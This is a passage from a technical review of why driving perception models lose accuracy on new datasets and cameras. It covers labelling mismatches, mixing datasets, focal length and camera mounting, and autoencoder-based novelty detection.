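| BGCNet, specialised | 8.8 | 10.2 | 4.1 | 41.4 |
| Cascade R-CNN, general | 11.2 | 8.8 | 6.2 | 36.5 |

The two versions of Faster R-CNN differ only in adjustments such as the preset shapes of the boxes and the scaling of the images. When the model was trained on CityPersons, these adjustments lowered its miss rate on CityPersons from 24.1% to 15.4% but raised it on Caltech from 17.6% to 21.1%. When it was trained on Caltech, the adjusted version did better on both datasets. The comparison between BGCNet and Cascade R-CNN, which use the same network to extract image features, supports the researchers' case more consistently. BGCNet always did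 better than Cascade R-CNN on the dataset used for training and worse on a different one.

Every detector trained on Caltech did badly on CityPersons. Caltech has many more images, but they average one pedestrian every three frames and contain just 1,273 different people. CityPersons has 19,238 people in 2,975 images. For a pedestrian detector, the number of different people seems to matter more than the number of frames.

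### Different labelling rules

Even a detector that finds every object can score lower on a new dataset if the labelling rules differ. Liao, Acuna and colleagues give several examples in *Transferring Labels to Solve Annotation Mismatches Across Object Detection Datasets* (2024). Waymo's labellers drew one box around a bicycle and its rider, while Cityscapes labels the two separately. Waymo's labellers also ignored parked bicycles, whereas nuImages labels every visible bicycle, so a detector that had learnt the nuImages rules perfectly would get a false positive for each parked bicycle in Waymo's images. The nuImages labellers also estimated the hidden parts of objects, while Waymo's boxes cover only what is visible.

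To measure the effect, Liao and colleagues relabelled samples of three datasets under another dataset's rules, then scored the original labels as if a detector had produced them. The nuScenes labels scored 24.4% mAP under the nuImages rules. Under Waymo's rules for cyclists, the nuImages labels scored 24.3% and the labels of Mapillary Vistas, a collection of street photographs, scored 11.1%. A detector that reproduced the original labels exactly would get the same scores. The researchers picked these pairs because their rules clearly conflict, so most pairs of datasets should differ less.

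The datasets also label different classes. In *Bridging Annotation Gaps*, Kennerley, Schönlieb and colleagues (2025) count three classes in Waymo's data, eight in Cityscapes and 24 in nuImages. Waymo's single "vehicle" class covers five classes in Cityscapes and nine in nuImages. *MAGneT-3D* (2026) reports that the classes and typical positions of labelled objects differ between the Waymo, nuScenes, Lyft and ONCE datasets.

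Researchers often reduce this problem by scoring only the classes that two datasets share. Chakraborty and colleagues went further and replaced each predicted class name with the closest name in the test dataset. This raised mAP by only 0.012 to 0.036, so mismatched names explain little of the loss in their tests. But renaming did not change the boxes, so it could not correct for differences between datasets in where a box should end or whether a parked bicycle needs one.

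### Does mixing datasets close the gap?

If narrow training data cause much of the loss, training on several datasets at once should help. Hasan and colleagues found some support for this. They trained Cascade R-CNN on Wider Pedestrian, which has 90,000 images from streets and surveillance cameras. Its miss rate on Caltech was 3.2%, compared with 6.2% for the same detector trained on Caltech itself, so varied data from elsewhere can be better than monotonous local data. But variety helped most when the training images also resembled the test images. On CityPersons, the Wider Pedestrian model had a miss rate of 16.0%, compared with 11.2% for the local model and 10.9% for a model trained on EuroCity Persons, which covers 31 European cities from a car's viewpoint.

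Merging the datasets did not lower the miss rate on CityPersons, which was again 10.9% when Hasan and colleagues combined EuroCity Persons with Wider Pedestrian and a third collection of crowd scenes. It fell to 9.7% when they trained on the other two collections first and then on EuroCity Persons, the most relevant of the three.

Mixing datasets in training can also make a detector worse. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Uni3D*, trained a LiDAR detector on Waymo and measured an AP of 75.1% on Waymo's validation data. When they added nuScenes to the training set, AP fell to 66.7%. The researchers blame differences in sensors, object sizes and class definitions. One of the worst problems was mismatched settings. KITTI's standard set-up uses only points in front of the car, while Waymo's covers all directions. A detector trained on both with these settings scored 26.9% on Waymo. Using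 the same range for both datasets and adding the researchers' own corrections raised this to 74.8%. *Uni²Det* (2024) reports that the method of Zhang and colleagues still sometimes did worse on Waymo than training on Waymo alone, and presents a method that gained from every mixture tested.

Results from 2025 and 2026 vary by task. In *Generative Texture Diversification of 3D Pedestrians for Robust Autonomous Driving Perception* (2026), mixing datasets improved pedestrian detection in 2D images by up to 4% but worsened LiDAR detection by nearly 20% in some settings. Adding synthetic pedestrians to BDD100K raised the score on KITTI only from 49.0 to 50.8. *CoIn3D* (2026) found that merging nuScenes, Waymo and Lyft did not help multi-camera 3D object detectors until the researchers corrected for differences in camera set-up. Jaipuria and colleagues had a similar problem in 2020, when mixing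 KITTI with nuScenes "completely confounded" their distance estimates, which they attributed to the cameras.

By contrast, *UniFlow* (2025) reports that mixing datasets helped a model that estimates the motion of each LiDAR point. That task doesn't need object classes, and the researchers suggest that conflicting classes may explain why merging datasets hurts detectors. This fits the labelling evidence, although motion estimation differs from detection in other ways.

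Kennerley and colleagues tested this idea more directly by converting the labels of other datasets to follow the target dataset's rules. The added data raised the AP on Cityscapes, which has about 3,000 training images, from 55.2% to 60.0%. On BDD100K, which has about 70,000, the AP fell from 57.2% to 56.1%. Training for twice as long raised it to 57.6%, but the researchers do not report a result for BDD100K alone with the longer training. Extra datasets seem to help most when the target dataset is small.

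A small amount of labelled data from the new place can also recover much of the loss. Qiu and colleagues added 30% of TJ4DRadSet's training data to the whole of View-of-Delft, and BEVFusion's mAP on TJ4DRadSet rose from 22.0% to 29.9%. It reached 32.5% when they also varied the images' brightness and texture patterns during training, still short of the local model's 35.5%. They give no score for a model trained on the 30% alone, so how much the View-of-Delft data helped is unclear. Wang and colleagues did compare against training on local data alone, and found that detectors trained on Lyft or Waymo and then on 20 labelled KITTI scenes did about as well on KITTI as one trained from scratch on 500 KITTI scenes.

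## How much of the loss comes from the camera and its mounting?

Driving datasets nearly always use different cameras, often mounted in different positions. These differences matter most for models that estimate distance. A single image does not record distance, so a network has to infer it from cues such as how large a car looks and where its wheels meet the road in the image. Both cues depend on the camera as well as the scene.

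### Focal length and distance

A camera's focal length, measured in pixels, fixes how large an object appears in the image:

pixel height = focal length × object height / distance

*MAGneT-3D*, a study of single-camera 3D object detection, gives focal lengths of 2,059 pixels for Waymo's front camera and 1,266 pixels for nuScenes' front camera. A car 1.5 metres tall and 30 metres away is therefore 2,059 × 1.5 / 30 = 103 pixels tall in a Waymo image, but only 63 in a nuScenes image. A model that has learnt the scale of nuScenes would place the 103-pixel car at 1,266 × 1.5 / 103 = 18.4 metres, nearly 12 metres too close. A model that has learnt Waymo's scale would place the 63-pixel car at 49 metres, about 19 metres too far.

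The error is proportional to distance. nuScenes scoring counts a detection only if its centre is near the true centre on the ground, within 4 metres at the most lenient setting. The nuScenes model's error would exceed that limit for every Waymo car more than about 10 metres away. The formula is also slightly inexact for whole cars. *Rethinking Geometric Depth in Monocular 3D Object Detection* (2026) points out that an object's height in the image gives the distance to its visible front surface, and the centre of a car is further back.

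This example assumes that the model receives both images at their original size. Shrinking an image shrinks its focal length in pixels by the same factor, so resizing changes the error. The table shows where a model with the scale of nuScenes would place a car that is 30 metres away, both with the original images and with all images resized to the same width. ONCE is a Chinese dataset.

| Test data | Image width (pixels) | Focal length (pixels) | Field of view | Estimate at original size | Estimate at equal width |
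|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 1,600 | 1,266 | 70° | 30.0 m | 30.0 m |
| Waymo | 1,920 | 2,059 | 50° | 18.4 m | 22.1 m |
| Lyft | 1,224 | 844 | 70° | 45.0 m | 34.4 m |
| ONCE | 1,920 | 960 | 90° | 39.6 m | 47.5 m |

Resizing reduces the error for Waymo and Lyft but increases it for ONCE, whose camera has the widest view. Resizing the images to the same height instead would give different errors. *Generalizing Monocular 3D Object Detection* (2025) reports a ratio of focal length to half the image height of 3.82 for KITTI and 2.82 for nuScenes. With images of equal height, the nuScenes model would therefore estimate the distance to a KITTI car 30 metres away as about 22 metres.

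### Camera height, tilt and lane lines

Some networks ignore apparent size. Van Dijk and de Croon (2019), in *How do neural networks see depth in single images?*, pasted cars into KITTI images to test MonoDepth, a network that estimates the distance of every pixel. When they changed only a car's size, the estimated distance stayed the same. When they changed only its vertical position, the estimate followed. On a flat road, this cue works as follows:

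pixels below the horizon = focal length × camera height / distance

A network that relies on position is just as sensitive to focal length, and it also depends on the camera's height and tilt. With the focal length of nuScenes and a camera 1.5 metres above the road, a car 30 metres away meets the road 63 pixels below the horizon. If the camera is only 1 metre up, this gap shrinks to 42 pixels, and a model trained with the higher camera would place the car at 45 metres. Tilting the higher camera up by one degree moves the image down by 22 pixels, so the model would place the car at 22 metres. With a one-degree tilt down, it would place the car at 46 metres.

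A network could correct for tilt by finding the horizon, but MonoDepth corrected for it only partly. For every ten pixels that the true horizon moved, the horizon implied by MonoDepth's distance estimates moved six or seven. Carmakers control the tilt mechanically. Under Tesla's service instructions, technicians adjust the front camera with a special wrench, and one turn changes the tilt by 0.5 to 1.5 degrees.

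Height and tilt also move lane lines. On a straight, flat road, a lane line runs up the image to a vanishing point on the horizon. Its slope depends on its sideways distance from the camera divided by the camera's height, not on focal length. A line 1.8 metres to one side leans 50 degrees from the vertical if the camera is 1.5 metres up, and 61 degrees if it is 1 metre up. Tilting the camera moves the lines up or down, while turning it sideways moves the vanishing point left or right. An off-centre camera makes the lines look as if the car had drifted in its lane, so a steering model may try to correct for drift when the car is centred.

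Squashing an image has a similar effect. If an engineer shrinks Udacity's frames to fit the Yale network without cropping, the height shrinks by twice the factor that the width does. The line at 50 degrees would then lean 67 degrees, or 58 degrees in Comma.ai's wider frames. Two datasets with identical cameras and roads could therefore show different lane slopes if researchers prepared the images differently.

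Tests on real lane data rarely isolate these effects. *GLane3D* (2025) takes lane detectors trained on the OpenLane dataset and tests them on the Apollo dataset, where the camera positions, surroundings and lane layouts all differ. Its main score also allows errors of up to 1.5 metres, which can hide mistakes in locating lines close to the car.

### One front camera, four datasets

To measure the loss on real recordings, the researchers behind *MAGneT-3D* trained detectors separately on nuScenes, Waymo and Lyft. They tested each one on all three and on ONCE, using front-camera video and three shared classes (vehicles, pedestrians and bicycles). Their main score is the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS), which depends on how many objects a detector finds and how accurately it describes them. Its standard form is

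NDS = (5 × mAP + Σ (1 − error)) / 10

The sum covers average errors in position, size, orientation, speed and attributes such as whether a car is parked, with each error capped at 1. One detector in *RoboBEV* (2023), for example, has an mAP of 0.351 and errors that add up to 1.81, which gives an NDS of 0.495. The version in *MAGneT-3D* uses only the errors in position, size and orientation.

The table gives the NDS in per cent for StreamPETR, an existing detector that the researchers used as a baseline, and for their own detector, also called MAGneT-3D.

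| Detector and training data | nuScenes | Waymo | Lyft | ONCE | Average on unseen datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StreamPETR, nuScenes | 28.5 | 13.1 | 10.6 | 12.7 | 12.1 |
| StreamPETR, Waymo | 9.3 | 38.0 | 8.9 | 10.2 | 9.5 |
| StreamPETR, Lyft | 5.4 | 4.4 | 32.6 | 11.2 | 7.0 |
| MAGneT-3D, nuScenes | 32.9 | 17.2 | 19.5 | 19.1 | 18.6 |
| MAGneT-3D, Waymo | 18.8 | 39.3 | 19.5 | 14.0 | 17.4 |
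| MAGneT-3D, Lyft | 7.7 | 11.6 | 34.5 | 11.9 | 10.4 |

StreamPETR trained on nuScenes has an NDS of 28.5 on nuScenes but averages 12.1 on other datasets. On Waymo and Lyft, it scores about a third as high as a StreamPETR trained on the same dataset it is tested on. A low NDS can also make a model look better than it is. StreamPETR trained on Lyft has an mAP of 0.0 on Waymo but still gets an NDS of 4.4, because NDS gives points for accurately describing any objects the model does match.

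The researchers trace part of the loss to StreamPETR's object queries, each of which is a starting guess that an object may be at a certain point in space. Training moves these points towards places where labelled objects occur, and they stay fixed afterwards. Later layers refine each guess, but usually only slightly. If the training camera covers 70 degrees of the road, few queries lie outside that angle, so the detector has few starting guesses for the objects that a wider camera captures there. Labelled objects in ONCE span 92.3 degrees, but the predictions of StreamPETR trained on nuScenes spanned only 72.6 degrees, compared with 99.2 for MAGneT-3D.

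MAGneT-3D computes its starting points from each image instead of using fixed queries. A small network locates the centres of objects in the image and estimates their distances, and the method then uses the camera's focal length to convert these into positions in space. MAGneT-3D also trains the refining layers to make larger corrections and adds a step that removes duplicate detections. These two changes have little to do with the camera, but on their own they raised StreamPETR's average on unseen datasets from 12.1 to 13.9. The full gain to 18.6 therefore overstates what better camera geometry contributed.

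### Correcting for focal length

MAGneT-3D also corrects for focal length in two ways. First, its network predicts distance divided by focal length, which the researchers call virtual depth. Rearranging the formula for pixel height gives

distance / focal length = object height / pixel height

The right-hand side does not involve the camera. For the 103-pixel car in Waymo, the network should output 1.5 / 103 = 0.0146, and multiplying this by Waymo's focal length gives the correct 30 metres. The method needs the new camera's focal length, and it cannot correct for cars larger or smaller than those in the training data.

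The second correction changes how the network sorts objects by size. Like many detectors, it processes the image at several resolutions and assigns large objects to the coarse levels and small ones to the fine levels. If the boundary between two levels were at 96 pixels, a car 30 metres away would fall below it in nuScenes (63 pixels) and above it in Waymo (103 pixels), so different parts of the network would handle the same car. MAGneT-3D instead divides each object's pixel size by the focal length. The car then has a size of 0.05 in both datasets and goes to the same level.

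Removing virtual depth lowered the average NDS on unseen datasets from 18.6 to 14.8, but on nuScenes only from 32.9 to 31.2, so the correction mainly helps with new cameras. The score fell by 6.1 points on ONCE, 3.3 on Waymo and 2.1 on Lyft. The datasets rank in the same order by distance error for images of equal width. Three datasets are too few to establish a pattern, but this ranking is expected from the geometry.

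Removing the size correction had a larger effect, lowering the average on the unseen datasets by 32%, to 12.7. But it also lowered the score on nuScenes by 28%, from 32.9 to 23.7, so most of the correction's benefit seems to be general rather than specific to new cameras.

In other tests, correcting for focal length recovered much more of the loss. *Towards Domain Generalization for Multi-view 3D Object Detection in Bird-Eye-View* (2023) reports that separating the distance estimate from the camera's focal length raised a detector's cross-dataset score, a variant of NDS, from 0.178 to 0.393. The paper's other two techniques together added only 0.022.

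*Towards Intrinsic-Aware Monocular 3D Object Detection* (Zhang, Kumar and Liu, 2026) reports a similar effect when mixing datasets. The AP of a detector called MonoCoP on KITTI fell from 24.0% when trained on KITTI alone to 17.3% when trained on KITTI and nuScenes together. Virtual depth restored it to 23.2%, so most of the harm from mixing these two datasets came from their different focal lengths. The paper's own detector, which receives a description of how each focal length changes the picture, rose from 24.4% to 26.5% with the mixed data. In another test, giving MonoCoP a focal length that was wrong by 15 pixels in 750, or 2%, lowered its AP from 22.5% to 15.4%. A 2% error in distance is only 60 centimetres at 30 metres, but these tests require the predicted and true boxes to overlap closely.

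### The same scenes from another position

A correction shows only how much of the loss one method can recover. To measure how much of it the camera itself causes, researchers have to keep the scenes the same and change only the camera, which is easiest in a simulator.

*CHARM3R* (Kumar, Guo and colleagues, 2025) varied the camera's height in the CARLA simulator. A detector called GUP Net, trained on images taken from the height of an ordinary car, had an average precision (AP) of 53.8% at that height. Its AP fell to 7.2% with the camera 76 centimetres higher, as on a truck, and to 9.5% with the camera 70 centimetres lower. The main problem was the predicted distances. Replacing them with the true ones raised the AP for the higher camera to 39.0%, whereas correcting the box sizes made no difference.

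As a remedy, Kumar and colleagues averaged two distance estimates, one learnt by the network and one calculated from the camera's height and the point where the object meets the road. With the higher camera, the learnt estimates were on average 0.63 metres too short and the calculated ones 0.55 metres too long. Averaging them inside the detector raised the AP to 27.3%, still far below the 62.3% of a detector trained at that height. They also offer a mathematical proof that the calculated estimates must be too long, but it omits a term that would cancel the error exactly. On a flat road, the calculation gives the right distance if the camera height and contact point are correct. The more likely cause of the error is that a network trained at one camera height misplaces the contact point at another.

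In *Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection*, Embacher, Holtz and colleagues (2025) compared two realistic camera mountings. Their CamShift dataset contains 850 simulated scenes, each recorded simultaneously by six cameras positioned as on an SUV and six as on a subcompact car. The subcompact's cameras are 50 centimetres lower and closer together but have the same focal lengths. Changing the mounting between training and testing lowered the mAP of six detectors by an average of 19.6 points. The loss was about equal in both directions, so neither mounting was better for training. For detectors trained on the SUV and tested on the subcompact, the average position error grew by 0.34 metres.

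The table gives the mAP in per cent on the subcompact's images. For the last column, the researchers used a neural network to reconstruct each SUV scene in 3D, generated the images that the subcompact's cameras would have taken, and trained on those.

| Detector | Trained on subcompact | Trained on SUV | Trained on converted SUV images |
|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 46.1 | 29.7 | 43.1 |
| PETR | 43.6 | 14.9 | 35.1 |
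| StreamPETR | 52.7 | 17.3 | 44.8 |
| BEVDet | 41.9 | 29.4 | 29.5 |
| BEVFormer-S | 56.6 | 48.8 | 50.6 |
| BEVFormer | 61.1 | 50.8 | 52.1 |

When only the mounting changes, StreamPETR keeps 33% of its mAP and BEVFormer keeps 83%. In *MAGneT-3D*'s tests on real data, StreamPETR trained on nuScenes had 14% of the local detector's mAP on Waymo and 18% on Lyft. The set-ups differ too much to subtract one loss from the other.

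Embacher and colleagues attribute BEVFormer's advantage to its fixed grid of points around the car. BEVFormer uses the camera's known position to calculate each point's matching location in the image, so a new mounting changes the calculation but not the grid. PETR and StreamPETR instead attach three-dimensional position information to the image features, and seem to learn patterns that hold only for the training cameras. Converting the images reduced the average loss on the subcompact from 18.5 to 7.8 points, although BEVDet hardly improved.

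Giving a network the camera's true position can even cause the failure. In *Towards Viewpoint-Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving with 3D Foundation Model Priors*, Hashimoto, Goto and colleagues (2026) tested networks that plan a car's path from images, using nuScenes scenes redrawn as if the cameras had moved. Moving all the cameras one metre forward raised their planner's average path error from 0.49 to 6.61 metres. When they kept the new images but entered the old camera positions, the error fell to 0.51 metres. Evidently, almost all of the added error came from position values that were absent from the training data.

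VR-Drive, an earlier planner trained on artificial views from many camera positions, had an error of at most 0.72 metres across all the changes. However, a planner that used no images had an error of 0.29 metres, lower than any of the camera-based ones. The test compares each planned path with the one the human driver took, and the car's recent motion predicts that path well. The errors are therefore a better guide to how sensitive a network is to its cameras than to how well it would drive.

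### Measuring the distance between camera rigs

A vehicle's camera rig is defined by the number, position, direction and field of view of its cameras. In *Understanding Cross-Rig Generalization in Automotive Perception*, Bader, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) asked whether the difference between two rigs predicts how much accuracy a detector loses. The researchers, from Porsche and the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, recorded identical CARLA scenes with 14 rigs on vehicles from sports cars to a fire engine. Five of the rigs each change one property of a basic eight-camera rig: camera position, direction, field of view, or number of cameras (fewer or more).

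To compare two rigs, they first calculate a cost for each possible pair of cameras, one from each rig:

cost = λₜ × difference in position + λᵣ × difference in direction + λ_f × difference in field of view

They then pair the cameras so that the total cost is as low as possible, and combine the average cost with a penalty for unequal numbers of cameras:

rig distance = α × average cost + (1 − α) × |N_A − N_B| / max(N_A, N_B)

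Here N_A and N_B are the numbers of cameras on the two rigs. The researchers fitted the weights (the λs and α) on the basic rig and its five variants to make the rig distance match each detector's relative loss of mAP. They then checked on the other rigs whether larger distances went with larger losses. A rank correlation of 1 means the distances and losses rank in the same order, and 0 means the two rankings are unrelated.

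| Detector | Rank correlation | Without position | Without field of view | Fitted weight, position | Fitted weight, field of view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVDet | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.33 | 2.43 | 0.23 |
| BEVFusion | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.33 | 2.18 | 0.29 |
| PETR | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.79 | 2.28 | 0.11 |
| Fast-BEV | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For three of the detectors, the rig distance helps predict which transfers will go badly. Bader and colleagues conclude that position is the main cause of the losses because it has the largest fitted weight, but their own results show that it matters most only for PETR. For BEVDet and BEVFusion, removing position hardly changes the correlation, while removing field of view more than halves it. The weights are not comparable because they multiply quantities in different units. For BEVDet, a half-metre difference in position adds 2.43 × 0.5 = 1.2 to the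 weighted sum, while a 25-degree difference in field of view adds 0.23 × 25 = 5.8.

BEVDet, BEVFusion and PETR failed almost completely in the tests when the field of view changed. *UniDrive* (2024) likewise found that changes to the camera's internal geometry, which includes focal length, were the hardest to handle, with accuracy mostly below 20%. Changes in camera height lowered accuracy by more than 10%, and moving the cameras horizontally had a smaller effect.

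Fast-BEV's low correlation may come from a fault in the fitting. Its three λs are all exactly 1, which suggests that the fitting never moved them from their starting values. With one set of weights fitted to all four detectors together, Fast-BEV's correlation rose to 0.59.

They also trained BEVFusion on a mixture of images from six rigs, using the same total amount of data as for one rig. On three new rigs, it fell short of the detectors trained on those rigs by 38%, 71% and 48%. The paper prints these figures as negative numbers, which would be gains under its formula, but the discussion describes them as losses. Mixing improved the average result on new rigs, but the best detectors trained on a single rig still transferred better. Six rigs may be too few, or their views may differ too much from those of the new vehicles.

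The detectors in this benchmark were weak even when tested with the camera setup they were trained on. Their average mAP scores were 0.09 to 0.16, partly because the researchers had only 80 scenes for training and validation. With scores this low, small absolute differences become large percentage differences. The simulated cameras also lack the lens distortion and colour differences of real ones, so the tests measure only the effect of geometry. Checking the results on real roads would require two complete rigs filming the same drive from different heights, and in 2025 Embacher and colleagues knew of no public dataset recorded this way.

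## How does a novelty detector decide that an image is unfamiliar?

Measuring the losses in the previous sections required labelled images from the second dataset. A car on a new road has no labels, so a novelty detector has to work from the image alone. Its designers cannot train it on every kind of unfamiliar scene because they do not know what the car will encounter. Four of the five detectors that Chen and colleagues compared in 2020 avoid this problem by using a network trained to rebuild familiar images and checking how well it rebuilds a new one.

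### Rebuilding the image

Richter and Roy (2017), in *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection*, used this method on a model race car that steered through hallways with a neural network. It relies on an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and rebuilds the image from them. The method has four steps:

1. Train the autoencoder on the same images as the driving network.
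2. Rebuild every training image and record the reconstruction error, which is the difference between the image and its copy.
3. Set a threshold at the 99th percentile of these errors, so that 99% of the training images fall below it.
4. Rebuild each new image, and treat it as novel if its error is above the threshold.

The reconstruction error is the mean squared error over all pixels:

MSE(x, y) = (1/K) Σ (x[k] − y[k])²

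Here x is the image, y is the rebuilt copy, K is the number of pixels, and x[k] and y[k] are the brightness of pixel k in each.

The method depends on severe compression. The autoencoder that Chen and colleagues built in 2019 reduces 9,600 pixels to 16 numbers. Sixteen numbers cannot describe an arbitrary picture, so the autoencoder learns to use them for patterns that recur in the training images, such as the edges of a road. It should reconstruct an image without those patterns poorly.

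When an image was novel, Richter and Roy's robot used a safe behaviour instead of its neural network while it collected new training data. In familiar surroundings it used the network and drove 50% faster than the safe behaviour allowed.

In *Autoencoder-based Semantic Novelty Detection*, Rausch, Motamedi Sedeh and Zhang (2021) repeated another of Richter and Roy's tests, in which the familiar images are handwritten digits and the novel ones are letters. Their autoencoder classified all 100 test digits as familiar and all 100 letters as novel. They then removed the digits 2, 3 and 5 from the training data and tested the detector on images of those digits. It classified 83% of them as familiar, probably because it could reconstruct them from strokes similar to those in the other seven digits. A low reconstruction error therefore doesn't show that the training data contained similar images.

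Rausch and colleagues reduced the misses to 8% by redesigning the autoencoder with a middle layer of seven units, to match the seven known digits. They then replaced the squared error with a classifier, which labelled the digit in the original image and in the rebuilt copy. If the two labels differed, the image counted as novel. This test caught every unfamiliar digit and letter, but it also flagged 20 of the 100 familiar digits.

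Another weakness of squared error on road images is that it averages over the whole picture. Suppose a ball covers 10 × 10 pixels of a 160 × 60 image, and the autoencoder leaves it out of the reconstruction, making each of those pixels wrong by half the brightness range. This adds 100 × 0.5² / 9,600 = 0.0026 to the error. A slight blur that makes every pixel wrong by a tenth of the range adds 0.01, nearly four times as much.

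### What the threshold costs

Earlier researchers based the threshold on the largest error of any training image, so a single odd image could raise it so far that the detector would miss most novel scenes. Rausch and colleagues explain that Richter and Roy instead chose a high percentile of the training errors to make the detector more robust.

The price of the 99th percentile is that about 1% of familiar images will also set off the alarm. At 20 frames a second, the rate of the Comma.ai camera, this means

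20 × 60 × 0.01 = 12 false alarms a minute.

A car that slowed down at each false alarm would be unpleasant to ride in and might be dangerous in traffic. Engineers can raise the threshold to reduce false alarms. *Enhancing Rover Mobility Monitoring* (2024) sets it at the 99.9th percentile for the Mars rover Curiosity, to limit the number of readings that people have to investigate. On a car, the same threshold would give about one false alarm a minute but would also let more unfamiliar images pass.

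The alarms would probably not be spread evenly. Successive frames are nearly identical, so 12 alarms could come from one odd stretch of road lasting 0.6 seconds. This limits what engineers can gain by waiting for several alarms in a row. Three consecutive false alarms would occur about once in 14 hours of driving if frames were independent, but far more often on real video.

The detector may also flag more than 1% of familiar images. An autoencoder usually rebuilds its training images better than new images from the same source, so a threshold based on training errors tends to be too low. The redesigned autoencoder of Rausch and colleagues flagged 8 of 100 familiar digits, although its threshold was meant to flag one. Setting the threshold on separate familiar drives would give a more realistic rate, but engineers would still need unfamiliar images to measure how many of those the detector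 misses.

### What a variational autoencoder adds

An ordinary autoencoder compresses an image into fixed numbers. A variational autoencoder (VAE) instead produces a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each number, then draws a random value:

z = μ + σ × ε

where ε comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The network rebuilds the image from these drawn values. Each new draw gives a slightly different copy, and the copies vary most at the pixels that the network is least sure about.

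Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = ½ Σ (μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²)

The sum runs over all the compressed numbers. The penalty is zero when every μ is 0 and every σ is 1. Without the penalty, training could shrink each σ towards zero, which would turn the VAE into an ordinary autoencoder.

In *Variational Autoencoder for End-to-End Control of Autonomous Driving with Novelty Detection*, Amini, Schwarting and colleagues trained a VAE on daytime video from a Toyota Prius in Boston. The VAE compresses each image into 25 numbers. One of these is also trained to match the curvature of the car's path, so a single network both steers and detects novelty. Its steering loss was 14% higher than that of a network that only steers.

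For each frame, the program makes 20 copies and computes a novelty score:

D = average over pixels of |pixel − mean of its copies| / standard deviation of its copies

The error at each pixel is divided by how much the copies typically vary there, so errors count most where the network was confident. An error of 0.2 counts as 1 if the copies typically vary by 0.2, but as 10 if they vary by only 0.02.

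With a threshold at the 95th percentile of the training scores, the detector flagged 97% of night-time frames and every frame from a camera malfunction that upset the colour balance. However, night is an extreme change from day, and Amini and colleagues did not test an ordinary autoencoder on the same frames, so the gain from the VAE is unknown. The threshold also flags 5% of familiar frames, which is 90 false alarms a minute at their camera's 30 frames a second.

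Dividing by the spread may hide important errors too. Amini and colleagues found the greatest uncertainty around nearby vehicles, the distant horizon and snow beside the road. The score gives less weight to errors in those places, so it may underrate the novelty of an unfamiliar vehicle. The VAEs in the 2020 Yale comparison avoid this problem by using only the reconstruction loss, but they lose the information about uncertainty.

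### From the raw image to a saliency map

All these detectors try to rebuild the whole scene, including parts that do not matter for steering. Chen and colleagues give the shape of clouds and the colour of shop signs as examples. When they trained an ordinary autoencoder on Udacity's images in 2019, it produced blurry copies of familiar and novel images alike, so its reconstruction errors did not separate the two well.

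Their first change was to give the autoencoder a saliency map instead of the camera image. A saliency map marks the pixels that most influenced a network's output, in this case the steering angle. They made the maps with VisualBackProp, a method that Bojarski, Firner and colleagues (2016) developed at NVIDIA to check what steering networks respond to.

Each convolutional layer produces a stack of feature maps, which are grids of numbers showing where the layer's patterns occur. The maps from early layers are detailed but include much that is irrelevant to steering. Those from later layers are more relevant but coarse. VisualBackProp combines them as follows:

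1. Average the feature maps in each layer, which leaves one map per layer.
2. Enlarge the map from the last convolutional layer to the size of the map before it.
3. Multiply the two maps, pixel by pixel.
4. Enlarge the result, multiply it by the next earlier map, and continue back to the input image.
5. Rescale the final map so that its values run from 0 to 1.

Because of the multiplication, a pixel is bright in the final map only if the network responded to that part of the image in every layer. The method took 2.0 milliseconds per image on a laptop graphics processor, compared with 24.6 for an established alternative that gave similar maps. A car that processes 20 frames a second has 50 milliseconds for all its work on each frame.

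Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers*, tested whether the marked areas control the steering. In 200 road images, they widened the marked areas by 30 pixels and shifted only those areas sideways. The steering output changed almost as much as when they shifted the whole image, and much less when they shifted only the background. Because of the widening, this supports the view that the general areas marked by the map control the steering, but not that the exact pixels do.

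Chen and colleagues expected the map to reveal unfamiliar scenes. If the steering network cannot find the features it learnt, the map should look garbled, and the autoencoder should then rebuild it badly. As a preliminary check, they trained one steering network on the real angles and another on random ones. The map from the network trained on real angles highlighted the road's edge, which suggests that the maps depend on what a network has learnt and not just on image contrast.

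### Structural similarity instead of squared error

Their second change was to replace squared error with the structural similarity index (SSIM), both to train the autoencoder and to score new images. SSIM compares two images in small patches, here 11 × 11 pixels, that slide across the picture. For a patch x and its rebuilt copy y,

SSIM(x, y) = [(2μₓμᵧ + c₁)(2σₓᵧ + c₂)] / [(μₓ² + μᵧ² + c₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + c₂)]

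where μₓ and μᵧ are the average brightness of each patch, σₓ² and σᵧ² are the variances, and σₓᵧ is the covariance, which measures whether the two patches get lighter and darker in the same places. The constants c₁ and c₂ prevent division by zero. A score of 1 means that the patches are identical, 0 that they do not correspond, and −1 that light and dark are reversed. Low scores now indicate novelty, so the threshold belongs at the bottom of the range of training scores rather than the top.

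Chen and colleagues illustrate the difference with two altered versions of one image:

| Change to the image | MSE | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise added | 91.7 | 0.64 |
| Brightness increased | 90.6 | 0.98 |

The formula, even without its two constants, explains why the SSIM scores differ so much. In a patch with an average brightness of 100, on a scale from 0 to 255, and a variance of 100, adding 9.5 to every pixel gives a squared error of about 90. The variances and the covariance stay the same, so only the averages matter, and SSIM is 2 × 100 × 109.5 / (100² + 109.5²) = 0.996. Random noise with the same squared error doesn't change the average but raises the variance of the copy from 100 to about 192, so SSIM falls to 2 × 100 / (100 + 192) = 0.68. In a smoother patch, with a variance of 25, the same noise lowers it to 0.35.

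Chen and colleagues consider this an advantage because earlier research had found that convolutional networks cope better with brighter images than with noisy ones. But tolerance of brightness is not always safe, because in their 2020 paper, brightening the images increased their steering network's error while the detectors based on squared error hardly reacted.

### Udacity against the model car

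Chen and colleagues trained the new detector on saliency maps from 80% of the Udacity images. To test it, they drew 500 random images from the remaining 20% and another 500 from the in-house recordings of their model car. The autoencoder was small, with three hidden layers of 64, 16 and 64 units.

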